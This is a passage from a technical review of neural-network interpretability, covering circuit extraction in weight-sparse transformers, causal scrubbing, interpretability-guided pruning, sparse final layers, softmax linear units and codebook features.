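The third circuit uses two attention heads to track whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. The first head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, the second head attends to the matching copy and retrieves the type.

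Gao and colleagues chose these three tasks because their circuits looked simple. Yet 1,500 edges touch the parts involved in telling one level of nesting from two, so reading a whole model from its weights is still a distant goal.

### Necessity, sufficiency and causal scrubbing

Extraction itself tests whether a circuit is sufficient, since the pruned model has to reach the target loss with every other node fixed at its average. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits are necessary. When they removed only a task's circuit from the network, performance on that task collapsed.

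Passing both tests shows that the circuit's nodes matter for the task and can perform it alone. It doesn't show that they work the same way when the rest of the network is present. For example, a node might detect names in the full model but only women's names once pruning removes its usual inputs. Removing the node would harm the full model and keeping it would help the pruned one, but an explanation based on the pruned model would be wrong about the full model.

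A stricter test comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), named after the method it introduces. An explanation of a network implies that certain activations are interchangeable, so the tester swaps them for activations from other inputs and checks whether the behaviour survives. For the circuits here, this means two kinds of swap:

- If the explanation gives two activations the same meaning, either should work in place of the other. The quote-type signal from one double-quoted string should therefore work in any other.
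- If the explanation treats a node as irrelevant, any activation that the node takes on ordinary text should work in its place.

Gao and colleagues report that their circuits don't fully pass the test. Swapping activations that supposedly have the same meaning works for some tasks but not others. For irrelevant nodes, they replaced each activation with its average. This is an easier test than replacing it with an activation from random text, because an average is constant and can't disturb the circuit differently on different inputs. In early experiments, random replacements disrupted the circuits much more.

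They argue that mean ablation, which fixes nodes at their average activations, does little harm. Fixing many nodes this way can put a network into a state that never occurs on real text, but they expect this to hurt performance much more often than help it. If so, mean ablation should make circuits look worse than they are. They also prefer it to activation patching, which swaps activations between the two prompts of a pair. In the variable-type task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the part of the circuit that tracks the name.

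The argument about unusual states is convincing for nodes chosen at random, but the extraction algorithm tries many combinations of nodes and keeps those that lower the task loss. If a few combinations happen to help for the wrong reasons, the algorithm is likely to find them.

### Circuits that solve the task differently

Drori's replication, done in the Anthropic Fellows Program, found several circuits that solved the task but didn't match what the full model was doing.

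The first test used a nonsense task. In the ordinary version, the model predicts the pronoun in sentences such as "when Rita went home, she". Drori replaced the correct pronoun with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The algorithm still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or roughly 95% probability on the nonsense word. The ordinary task took only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but the nonsense result means a 30-node circuit that solves a task isn't evidence that the model contains a mechanism for it.

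The necessity test would catch this circuit, because the full model can't do the nonsense task. It is less useful against the other problems, which involve tasks that the full model does well.

In one circuit for the ordinary pronoun task, the important attention head attends equally to every token, whereas in the full model it attends strongly to the name. The circuit still gives the right answers because the pruning algorithm kept only value nodes that respond strongly to names and weakly to everything else, so the head picks up the name's information even with uniform attention. The circuit therefore doesn't show how the full model finds the name.

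Other nodes respond to different things in the pruned and full models. One is negative on women's names in the pruned model but positive on men's names in the full model. Another appears to detect questions after pruning, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't depend on whether the sentence is a question. Labels based on the pruned model would therefore be wrong for these nodes in the full model.

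The most informative test used sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori extracted circuits using only sentences in which the two people have opposite genders. On those sentences, a circuit can choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. The second rule fails when both people have the same gender.

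The full model was right about 89% of the time on opposite-gender sentences and 81% on same-gender ones, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the extraction 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences, which means they implemented only the wrong rule. The settings were the same in every run, so chance alone could determine which rule a researcher would report.

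Adding same-gender sentences to the task examples would have ruled out the wrong rule. But this only works if someone has already thought of the alternative, and they may not have if the behaviour is unfamiliar.

Unlike OpenAI's procedure, Drori's set removed nodes to zero instead of their averages, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 nodes. OpenAI's circuits may therefore be more faithful than Drori's. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit correctly predicted failures in the full model, which is a reason to think that at least some of them are.

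### Normalisation and ablations that cancel out

Part of the problem comes from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Pruning removes most of what nodes write to the stream, so its size shrinks and the division enlarges whatever is left.

As an invented example, suppose the vector in the full model has size 10 and a component of 1 in the direction of the right answer. After normalisation, the component is 0.1. A circuit keeps only half of the original component, 0.5, but removing the other nodes also reduces the vector's size to 2. The normalised component is then $0.5/2 = 0.25$, so it has 2.5 times the effect it had in the full model, even though the original component was halved.

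Drori tried to prevent this by recording the divisors in the full model and using them in the pruned one. In the example, the component would then be $0.5/10 = 0.05$, and the circuit would need more nodes. The extracted circuits did become much larger. They handled same-gender sentences better in the wider of two models but worse in the narrower one, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation. Drori tuned the extraction settings only once for each model and task, so an unlucky choice might explain part of this difference.

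A researcher who works on parameter decomposition, a way of splitting a network's weights into simpler components, suggested another cause in a comment on the replication. In a large network, many nodes have strong effects that cancel each other out. If one node strongly promotes the word "is" and another suppresses it equally strongly, the full model doesn't predict "is". But an algorithm that removes the second node and keeps the first can make the model predict "is" using very few nodes. This would explain the nonsense circuit, although the researcher suspected it from similar results elsewhere and did not report testing it on Drori's models.

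The proposed remedy is to stop removing every outside node at once. Instead, the algorithm would remove changing subsets of them, chosen at random or by an adversary that tries to make the circuit fail. If $C$ is the circuit and $R$ is a set of nodes outside it, the adversarial version amounts to

$$\min_C \; \Big[ \max_R \; L_{\text{task}}(\text{remove } R) + \lambda\,|C| \Big]$$

The random version averages over many choices of $R$ instead of taking the maximum. Either way, the circuit has to give the right answer whether or not the other nodes are present. A circuit that promotes "is" only because the opposing nodes are missing would fail once they were restored. The commenter adds that this makes it unnecessary to freeze the divisors. The adversary needs some limits, because it could otherwise break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in particular inputs. One solution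 is to require it to choose a single set of nodes for a whole batch of prompts.

Drori stresses that these results show a problem with the extraction algorithm, not with sparse training. But they cast doubt on the 16-fold reduction in circuit size, because Gao and colleagues measured it using their own version of this algorithm. A more faithful method would probably find larger circuits in both sparse and dense models, and the ratio between their sizes could rise or fall. Drori proposes repeating the comparison once such a method exists.

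Post-hoc circuits can have similar problems. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) examines a popular tool that replaces a network's MLP layers with sparse substitutes. In a toy model with a known circuit, the tool could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step shortcuts that matched the model's behaviour but not how the model produced it.

### Testing weights without extracting a circuit

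Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test removes one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model. This avoids the main problem with extraction, which is that a search can find sets of removals whose effects cancel out. The test also uses ordinary text instead of a hand-made task, so it can show whether a weight has the same role everywhere.

An abstract listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports that 17–35% of nonzero weights are interpretable in sparse models, compared with 5–9% in dense ones. It appears to describe an earlier version of the same study. The figures match the preprint's results when the researchers check each description on a single piece of unseen text. When they check it on ten pieces and require a reliably high score, the rates fall to the much lower ones given earlier. (The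 preprint's own abstract gives 12–31%, which matches neither set.)

The stricter figures are more trustworthy because the method has a selection problem of its own. For each weight, a language model writes about 100 candidate descriptions, and the program keeps the best. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim work out what a meaningless description would score. If it applies to a random fraction $p$ of positions, restoring the weight there undoes about $p$ of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undoes about $1-p$. The score is the smaller of the first number and one minus the second:

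$$\min\big(p,\; 1-(1-p)\big) = p$$

Descriptions aren't allowed to apply to more than half of all positions, so a random one scores at most about 0.5, below the pass mark. But the best of 100 attempts can still pass by luck, in which case its high score won't carry over to new text. In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights was stable from one piece of text to another, compared with 47% in the dense model Pythia-70m.

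The percentages also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points across four describing models, and were higher with stronger ones. The sparse models scored higher with all four, so their ranking is much better established than any particular figure. For OpenAI's model, the researchers used a public collection of Python code because the original training data isn't public.

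Most of the descriptions check whether the current token belongs to a short list, and they seldom use tokens more than two or three positions away. One weight in OpenAI's quote-closing circuit needed more context. It stops the model from closing a string too early, and it is impossible to tell from a `"` alone whether it opens or closes a string. The best description that used only the current token scored −0.98, but one that could also use up to eight tokens before it scored 0.83.

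Reading a neuron's weights also shows how much a single label for it can leave out. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. A neuron in Drori's sparse model looks like a detector of speech verbs such as "whispered", but only six of its 20 most influential input weights respond to speech verbs. Three lower its activation on verbs of thought such as "believed", one lowers it on "would" and "could", seven respond to punctuation, and the other three have narrower triggers, such as the word "as". Some of these descriptions fell below the pass mark. The neuron's other 66 input weights had effects too small to measure.

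## Pruning guided by interpretability

The circuits described so far come from pruning a network down to one task. Engineers more often prune for compression. They remove weights or units from a trained network so that it is smaller and needs less compute to run, and try to preserve everything it could do. Compression takes far less compute than training a sparse model from scratch, so it would be useful if compressed networks were also easier to understand, or if engineers could use interpretability tools to decide what to remove. These are separate questions, because a tool can help engineers choose well and still leave a network that nobody understands.

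### What ordinary compression does to readability

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero, usually in several rounds with retraining in between. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) considered three hypotheses about how pruning affects interpretability. It might have no effect, improve interpretability by removing weights that obscure a simpler function, or reduce it by forcing the network to squeeze its concepts together.

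They tested this on ResNet-50, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. In each round, they removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. They then used network dissection to count the concept detectors among 2,048 units in the last layers. After eight rounds, with 16.8% of the weights left, neither the accuracy nor the number of detectors had fallen. With about 10% left, accuracy was one percentage point lower and the detectors had begun to disappear, especially those for objects and scenes. The results were similar in three networks with different random starting points, and they support the hypothesis that pruning doesn't affect interpretability until it reduces accuracy.

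This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that sparser models have smaller circuits. Network dissection examines units one at a time, and Frankle and Bau removed connections but no units. A unit that has lost five-sixths of its connections is easier to trace, but counting detectors doesn't measure that. Frankle and Bau's networks were also much denser than OpenAI's sparsest ones.

Von Rad and Seuffert reached a similar result in 2024 when they used the Mechanistic Interpretability Score to evaluate pruned versions of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). They removed individual weights, whole filters (pattern detectors applied across the whole image) or input channels, and reported no significant relationship between the share of weights removed and the score (correlation 0.092). The only networks that scored well while guessing almost at random were ones they hadn't retrained after pruning.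 The score was also consistently low for the units of the final layer, even though each represents one named class and should be among the easiest to understand. The weak correlation may therefore reflect problems with the score more than the effect of pruning on interpretability.

In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) examined whether a pruned network bases its predictions on the same evidence as the original. They removed 10% of the weights at a time from classifiers of bird species and skin lesions. After each round, they fitted a simple model that predicts the class from named concepts, and listed the three concepts with the largest weights. For the house sparrow, a grey breast stayed on the list, but a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill replaced black upperparts and brown as the main colour. For malignant lesions, the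 list came to include a pattern with no clinical relevance to malignancy. Heatmaps of the image regions behind a prediction also drifted from the bird to the background.

Their evidence that pruning itself caused this is weak. With about 28% of the weights left, the bird classifier's accuracy had dropped from 84.8% to 48%, and a network that makes many more mistakes will probably rely on the wrong features. The simple model was right 66% of the time at that point, so it gave a different answer from the network on at least 18% of the images, and its top concepts may not have been the ones the network used. A change in the list of top concepts also doesn't make a network less readable, since a bill shape is as easy to understand as a colour.

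Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, put numbers on the heatmaps. They pruned two convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and two vision transformers, which treat patches of the image like tokens. Their main score is the share of the heatmap's total that falls on the object, according to outlines that people have drawn:

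$$\text{score} = \frac{R_{\text{inside the outline}}}{R_{\text{whole image}}}$$

Both convolutional networks had a "sweet spot" at which accuracy and heatmap scores improved together, with 15% of the weights removed in ResNet-18 and 25.8% in ResNet-50. One transformer had a partial sweet spot at 50%, and the other had none. Under heavier pruning, the convolutional networks' heatmap scores held steady or rose while accuracy fell, but most of the transformers' scores fell along with accuracy. Cassano and colleagues conclude that pruning generally degrades interpretability, which fits their transformers better than their convolutional networks. The score also counts a heatmap as good only if it stays on the object, so if a network recognised fish by the water around them, an accurate heatmap of its reasoning would score badly.

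*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) likewise reports that light to moderate pruning makes heatmaps more focused and more faithful. Aggressive pruning merged distinct visual concepts even while accuracy held up. Frankle and Bau saw no such damage before accuracy fell, so the outcome probably depends on the pruning method and on how interpretability is measured. None of these studies suggests that pruning alone makes an ordinary network interpretable.

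### Old explanations of compressed language models

Companies often compress a language model after researchers have studied the full version, so it matters whether the findings still apply. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) took sparse autoencoders trained on full models and applied them to pruned ones. In their main experiment, they removed half the weights of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, without retraining.

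Magnitude pruning did the most damage because, like top-k, it ignores the inputs that weights act on. A method called Wanda avoids this by multiplying each weight's size by the typical size of its input, and SparseGPT also accounts for correlations between inputs. Gupte and colleagues show that the SAE's additional error is bounded by a quantity that depends on

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W\,x\|^2$$

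where $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights and $x$ is the layer's input. SparseGPT approximately minimises $\varepsilon^2$ itself, Wanda minimises a rougher version of it, and magnitude pruning minimises the size of $\Delta W$ alone.

The damage was easy to miss because, in the middle layers, magnitude pruning lowered the score for how well the model's predictions survive the SAE's reconstruction only from 0.989 to 0.964. But when Gupte and colleagues switched off the SAE features behind a spurious association, such as one between gender and profession, the intervention was 57% less effective than in the full model. The score on a test of whether switching off one concept leaves others alone fell by 79%. With Wanda, the losses were 21% and 28%. Anyone who relies on an SAE to monitor or edit a model should therefore repeat these tests after compressing the model.

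In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained new SAEs on pruned models and looked for features that matched those of the unpruned models. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. They suggest that pruning destroys generic features and spares specialised ones.

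Another possible explanation is that the SAEs for the full and lightly pruned models started from the same random weights. Some features may then match because training barely changed them, especially rare features, which get the fewest updates. These SAEs shared 50–80% of their features, while two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4%. Borobia and colleagues also report that ablating surviving features affected the output no more than ablating lost ones. However, both measurements include the SAE's reconstruction error, which could hide the effect of a single feature.

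### Choosing what to remove by relevance

Interpretability tools can also guide the pruning. One of them, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from a network's output and works backwards, dividing the credit for a prediction among the units of each layer. If $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ its weight to unit $j$ in the next layer, the version used for pruning computes

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{k} (a_k w_{kj})^+}\,R_j$$

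where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2 from three units below it. They get relevances of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so units in different layers can be compared directly.

Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, built a pruning method on this formula. It works as follows:

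1. Run a set of example images through the network.
2. For each image, give the correct class a relevance of 1 and pass the relevance back through every layer.
3. Add up each filter's relevance over all positions in the image, and average it over the examples.
4. Remove the 5% of filters with the lowest relevance, together with their connections.
5. Retrain the network, and repeat until it is small enough or its accuracy falls too far.

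They compared relevance with the size of a filter's weights and with a "Taylor" criterion, which uses gradients to estimate how much removing a filter would change the loss. All the networks had learned from ImageNet before Yeom and colleagues adapted them to smaller collections of images:

| Network and images | Filters removed | Accuracy before pruning | Weight size | Taylor | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
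| ResNet-50, scenes | 55% | 88.3% | 80.2% | 80.3% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-50, sports events | 55% | 96.2% | 88.3% | 87.6% | 94.2% |
| ResNet-50, cats and dogs | 60% | 98.4% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| VGG-16, scenes | 55% | 88.6% | 82.1% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| VGG-16, sports events | 55% | 96.0% | 90.2% | 91.8% | 93.3% |
| VGG-16, cats and dogs | 60% | 99.4% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| VGG-16, flowers | 70% | 82.3% | 71.8% | 72.1% | 74.6% |
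| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 91.0% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 93.4% |

Pruning by relevance did best in every row, though sometimes only slightly. Part of its lead over the Taylor criterion may come from keeping more computation. On the scenes, the relevance-pruned ResNet-50 needed 3.01 billion multiplications per image, and the Taylor version needed 2.45 billion. The relevance-pruned network needed fewer than the version pruned by weight size, so its lead over that version is more convincing.

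The advantage of pruning by relevance was larger without retraining. Yeom and colleagues narrowed each network to three random ImageNet classes, using ten images per class to compute relevance. Pruning by relevance left VGG-16 up to 27 percentage points more accurate than pruning by weight size, ResNet-18 up to 48 points and ResNet-50 up to 30.

### Pruning during training and afterwards

Whether the network can still learn after pruning affects both its accuracy and its features. OpenAI's method prunes during training, when removed weights can return and the rest of the network can adapt. Training can therefore find features that work with few connections. Pruning a finished network mostly selects among features that the dense network has already learned.

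Yeom and colleagues alternate pruning with retraining, which falls between these two cases because the remaining weights can adapt but removed filters don't return. Frankle and Bau reset the weights so that the network could learn almost from the beginning. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those recognised the same concept as before.

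Malik, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability-Aware Pruning for Efficient Medical Image Analysis*, pruned finished networks and describe no retraining. They tested VGG19, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on four medical collections, including bone X-rays and fetal ultrasound scans. To rank neurons, they used LRP, integrated gradients (which adds up gradients as an image changes from blank to complete) and DL-Backtrace, a method from their own company. With a varied sample of ten images per class, the average losses in accuracy were:

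| Neurons removed | LRP | Integrated gradients | DL-Backtrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.1 points (a slight gain) | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 1.8 points | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 19.6 points | 25.5 | 23.4 |
| 70% | 38.2 points | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Malik and colleagues report pruning rates of up to 80–85% with minimal loss, but only in some cases, mainly with the vision transformer. ResNet-50 was usually stable only up to 30%. Results differed widely between networks and datasets, which isn't visible in the averages, so a hospital couldn't count on safely removing half of a model's neurons. The study also gives no results for magnitude pruning, so it doesn't show that attribution methods are better than a simple rule for selecting neurons to remove.

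### Why an important unit may be unreadable

Malik and colleagues argue that their method helps clinicians because it highlights the neurons that matter. But they measured accuracy and did not test whether anyone understood the pruned networks better. Relevance measures how much a unit contributes to the right answer, and a unit can contribute a lot without having a meaning people can state.

Pruning by relevance may favour polysemantic units. Suppose one neuron responds only to dogs, which appear in 10% of the images, and its relevance on those images is 0.2. Its average relevance is then 0.02. Another neuron responds to ten unrelated things that together appear in half the images, with a relevance of 0.1 each time, so its average is 0.05. An algorithm that prunes the neurons with the lowest average first would remove the dog detector before the neuron that is harder to label.

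Importance also depends on how it is measured. In small networks with 3,000 hidden neurons, Yeom and colleagues compared the 250 neurons ranked lowest by relevance with the 250 ranked lowest by weight size. The overlap was between 0.2% and 9.8% on three tasks, while choosing at random would give about 8%. Yet networks pruned by either criterion kept most of their accuracy. A low rank therefore means that the network can do without the neuron as long as the others are in place, so the rank depends on those other neurons too.

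Measuring importance is harder still in language models that reason step by step before answering. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that the effects of single neurons cancel out, so importance can't be located in groups of fewer than about 100 neurons. Pruning based on each neuron's contribution to the final answer token made reasoning accuracy collapse but barely changed the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

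To make pruning favour readable units, engineers would have to include readability in the objective. Let $m_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ stays and 0 if it goes, and let $s_i$ be an interpretability score between 0 and 1. A simple version would be

$$\min_m \; L_{\text{task}}(m) + \sum_i m_i\,\big[\lambda + \mu(1-s_i)\big]$$

With $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\mu = 0.004$, a unit that scores 0.9 has to lower the loss by 0.0014 to be worth keeping, and one that scores 0.5 has to lower it by 0.003. The network could therefore keep a less interpretable unit if it lowered the loss enough. If training continued under this objective, the network could learn to raise the score without becoming easier to interpret, as with any other target.

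Pruning methods described as explainability-based mostly aim for efficiency rather than interpretability. *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026) cites relevance-based compression mainly because it preserves accuracy better than magnitude-based methods do. *C-SWAP* (2025), another explainability-aware compression method, cites 2022 work by Ganjdanesh, Gao and Huang that used saliency maps to guide pruning. These maps also measure importance, by showing which pixels matter to a prediction.

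Gupte and colleagues came closer to using interpretability itself. They found that pruning harmed SAEs most in the middle layers, perhaps because damage from earlier layers accumulates there. They therefore removed only 20% of the weights in the first layer, increased this to 60% by the middle of the network and kept it there, with the average staying at 50%. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, fell from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT. This result, which they call preliminary, shows that measuring interpretability can help engineers decide where to prune, but perplexity doesn't measure whether the SAEs worked better afterwards.

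### A sparse last layer on a dense network

A more modest approach is to prune only the part of the network where each connection is easiest to interpret. An image classifier's last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features below it. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the rest of the network unchanged and fitted a new last layer with few nonzero weights. For an ordinary linear model with features $X$, targets $y$ and $N$ examples, the objective is

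$$\min_{\beta,\beta_0}\; \frac{1}{2N}\|X\beta+\beta_0-y\|^2 + \lambda\Big[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\|\beta\|^2 + \alpha\|\beta\|_1\Big]$$

Wong and colleagues combined the L1 penalty with a penalty on squared weights. They fitted a series of layers with different values of $\lambda$, then chose the sparsest one with an accuracy within 5% of the best. In an ImageNet classifier, each class could then use about 20 to 30 features instead of 2,048, and accuracy fell from 74.03% to 72.24%. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on a dataset of ten kinds of places, but rose by 4.4 points for a classifier of insulting comments.

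The sparse layer's predictions depend mainly on the few features that remain. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten largest weights per class in the ImageNet model, accuracy was 69.8% with the sparse layer and 58.5% with the dense one. When they used only the other features, accuracy was 10.8% with the sparse layer and 55.2% with the dense one. A list of the top ten features is therefore a fair summary of the sparse layer but a poor one of the dense layer.

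They then tested whether people could predict the model's choices. Participants saw pictures of five features that the layer used for an unnamed class, along with their weights, and chose which of three photographs matched best. They picked the photograph the model scored highest in 63.0% of cases with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Both layers used the same underlying features, so the improvement came from using fewer of them. However, five features are a much smaller share of what the dense layer uses, so participants saw less of the basis for its choices.

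Sparse last layers also made some mistakes easier to explain. In over 30% of the ImageNet model's errors, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer. Wong and colleagues showed people these images without naming the classes. People thought the misleading feature was present about 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a random feature.

The features remain as dense as before, and possibly as polysemantic, and people still need post-hoc tools to label them. Wong and colleagues note that pictures of features from standard vision models are often hard to interpret. The pictures in their main text come from a network trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input. That network's features are easier to recognise, but the network was only 61.2% accurate even with its dense last layer.

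The method still revealed a problem in the original dense model. Wong and colleagues examined a classifier of toxic comments that other researchers had trained not to treat mentions of religion or nationality as evidence of toxicity. The sparse layer showed that this training had overcorrected, so the classifier treated such words as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments made the sparse version label them non-toxic 74.4% of the time. The same change worked on the original model 62.2% of the time, although its dense last layer gave little sign of the problem.

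## Limiting which units are active

Wong and colleagues' sparse last layer shows which features a prediction depends on but leaves the features unchanged. Limiting how many units can be active on any one input does change the features, because the network must learn units that are useful in small groups.

### Why fewer active units are easier to read

In a dense network, a feature can be a weak pattern of activation across hundreds of neurons, each of which also takes part in other patterns. A layer that can use only eight neurons at a time can't store features that way. Korznikov and colleagues trained a small language model with this limit. The output of an MLP layer in their model is a sum of at most eight fixed vectors, one for each active neuron, scaled by that neuron's activation. Explaining the output on a particular token therefore means examining at most eight contributions instead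 of thousands.

Limiting which units are active leaves the connections between them dense. Each of the 8,192 neurons in a layer reads from and writes to all 256 residual channels. On a single token, at most 64 pairs of active neurons link one MLP layer to the next, but over a long text any of the 67 million possible pairs could matter. So one prediction may have a short explanation even if explaining the whole layer takes a very long one. The limit also makes neurons depend on one another, since a neuron whose own input hasn't changed turns off if eight others become stronger than it. OpenAI's weight-sparse models also remove most of the connections, and use only a mild activation limit, AbsTopK.

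Nor does a limit guarantee that each neuron has one meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This makes superposition impossible, but some neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they imagine a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each of which is followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two:

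$$\text{on for A only: } \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82, \qquad \text{on for A and B: } \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

The polysemantic neuron has the lower loss, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic. They turned to sparse autoencoders, whose squared-error loss doesn't necessarily favor polysemantic neurons.

The example depends on the layer having too few neurons. With three neurons, at most one of them active at a time, the network could give A, B and C one neuron each, represent D by activating none of them, and reach a loss of zero. A wider layer therefore helps, but a language model probably has too many features for any practical width to remove the shortage completely.

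### The softmax linear unit

An earlier attempt at Anthropic used competition between neurons instead of a fixed limit. An ordinary GELU neuron multiplies its input $x$ by roughly $\sigma(1.7x)$, which depends on that neuron alone. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced this factor with a softmax, which compares all the neurons in the layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x), \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

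Take a layer of eight neurons and two input vectors of length 4, one concentrated in a single neuron and the other spread evenly over four:

| | One large value | Four equal values |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Softmax factor for each nonzero value | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Output of SoLU | (3.55, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.44, 0.44, 0.44, 0.44, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
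| Length of the output | 3.55 | 0.88 |
| Length after LayerNorm | 2.83 | 2.83 |

SoLU keeps most of the concentrated vector but shrinks the spread-out one to less than a quarter of its length. This difference favors aligning features with single neurons during training.

With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Elhage and colleagues almost closed this gap by adding an extra LayerNorm after SoLU to rescale the activations. From 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the new models performed like ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%. Results on most benchmarks were similar, though the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions.

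To test readability, team members spent one or two minutes per neuron looking for a pattern in about 20 passages that strongly activated it. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule or category, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. At each of five model sizes, they rated 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model, in random order and without knowing which model each neuron came from.

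In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons passed. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons that could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent ideas too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes, but they don't know whether that is the reason. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU doesn't account for the whole improvement.

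The readable neurons still helped the researchers, who had made almost no progress in understanding the first MLP layer of ordinary models. In the early layers of SoLU models, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A middle-layer neuron responded to a number only when it was a count of people.

### What the extra normalisation lets through

LayerNorm gives the two vectors in the table the same length again, which undoes the suppression. The softmax divides every neuron in the layer by the same sum, and LayerNorm cancels any factor that all the neurons share:

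$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x \cdot e^x)$$

The denominator of the softmax, through which neurons suppress one another, therefore changes the activations that researchers look at but not the ones that later layers receive. The exponential still increases large values relative to small ones, but when no single neuron dominates, LayerNorm can scale a pattern of many small activations back up.

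Elhage and colleagues suspect that the network uses this to carry hidden features onward. Some features get their own neurons and are easy to see, but others remain spread over many weak activations, where they may be easy to overlook and harder to study than in an ordinary model. To check, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples from a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. He knew which examples were which, so his judgement may have been biased, but the difference was large.

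The recovery in performance is circumstantial evidence for the same explanation, since the models improved once they could use superposition again. But the team originally added LayerNorm to make training easier, and easier training may account for part of the gain.

This problem also weakens the rating experiment, because the raters looked only at strong activations. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say that they no longer consider such ratings a good guide for designing monosemantic models. Having one meaning when strongly active turned out to be poor evidence that a neuron has one meaning overall, at least once engineers optimise for readable strong activations.

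### Codebook features

Weak activations can't carry hidden features if every unit is either fully on or off. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, built this into transformers by replacing a layer's activations with a few vectors from a learned list. They call the list a codebook and each vector in it a code. For an activation vector $a$, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between $a$ and every code $c_i$, which measures how closely their directions match.
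2. Choose the $k$ most similar codes.
3. Discard $a$ and pass on the sum of the chosen codes.

$$\cos(a,c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{\|a\|\,\|c_i\|}, \qquad a \;\to\; \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} c_i$$

Suppose $a$ is (3, 1), the codes are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2), and $k$ is 2. The codes' cosine similarities to $a$ are 0.95, 0.32 and 0.71, so the network passes on (2, 0) + (1, 2) = (3, 2). It would pass on the same vector for (30, 10), because cosine similarity ignores length. With $k=1$ and 10,000 codes, a codebook can transmit at most $\log_2 10{,}000$, or about 13.3 bits, per token. Larger values of $k$ allow many more combinations, which can again carry information that isn't apparent from the individual codes.

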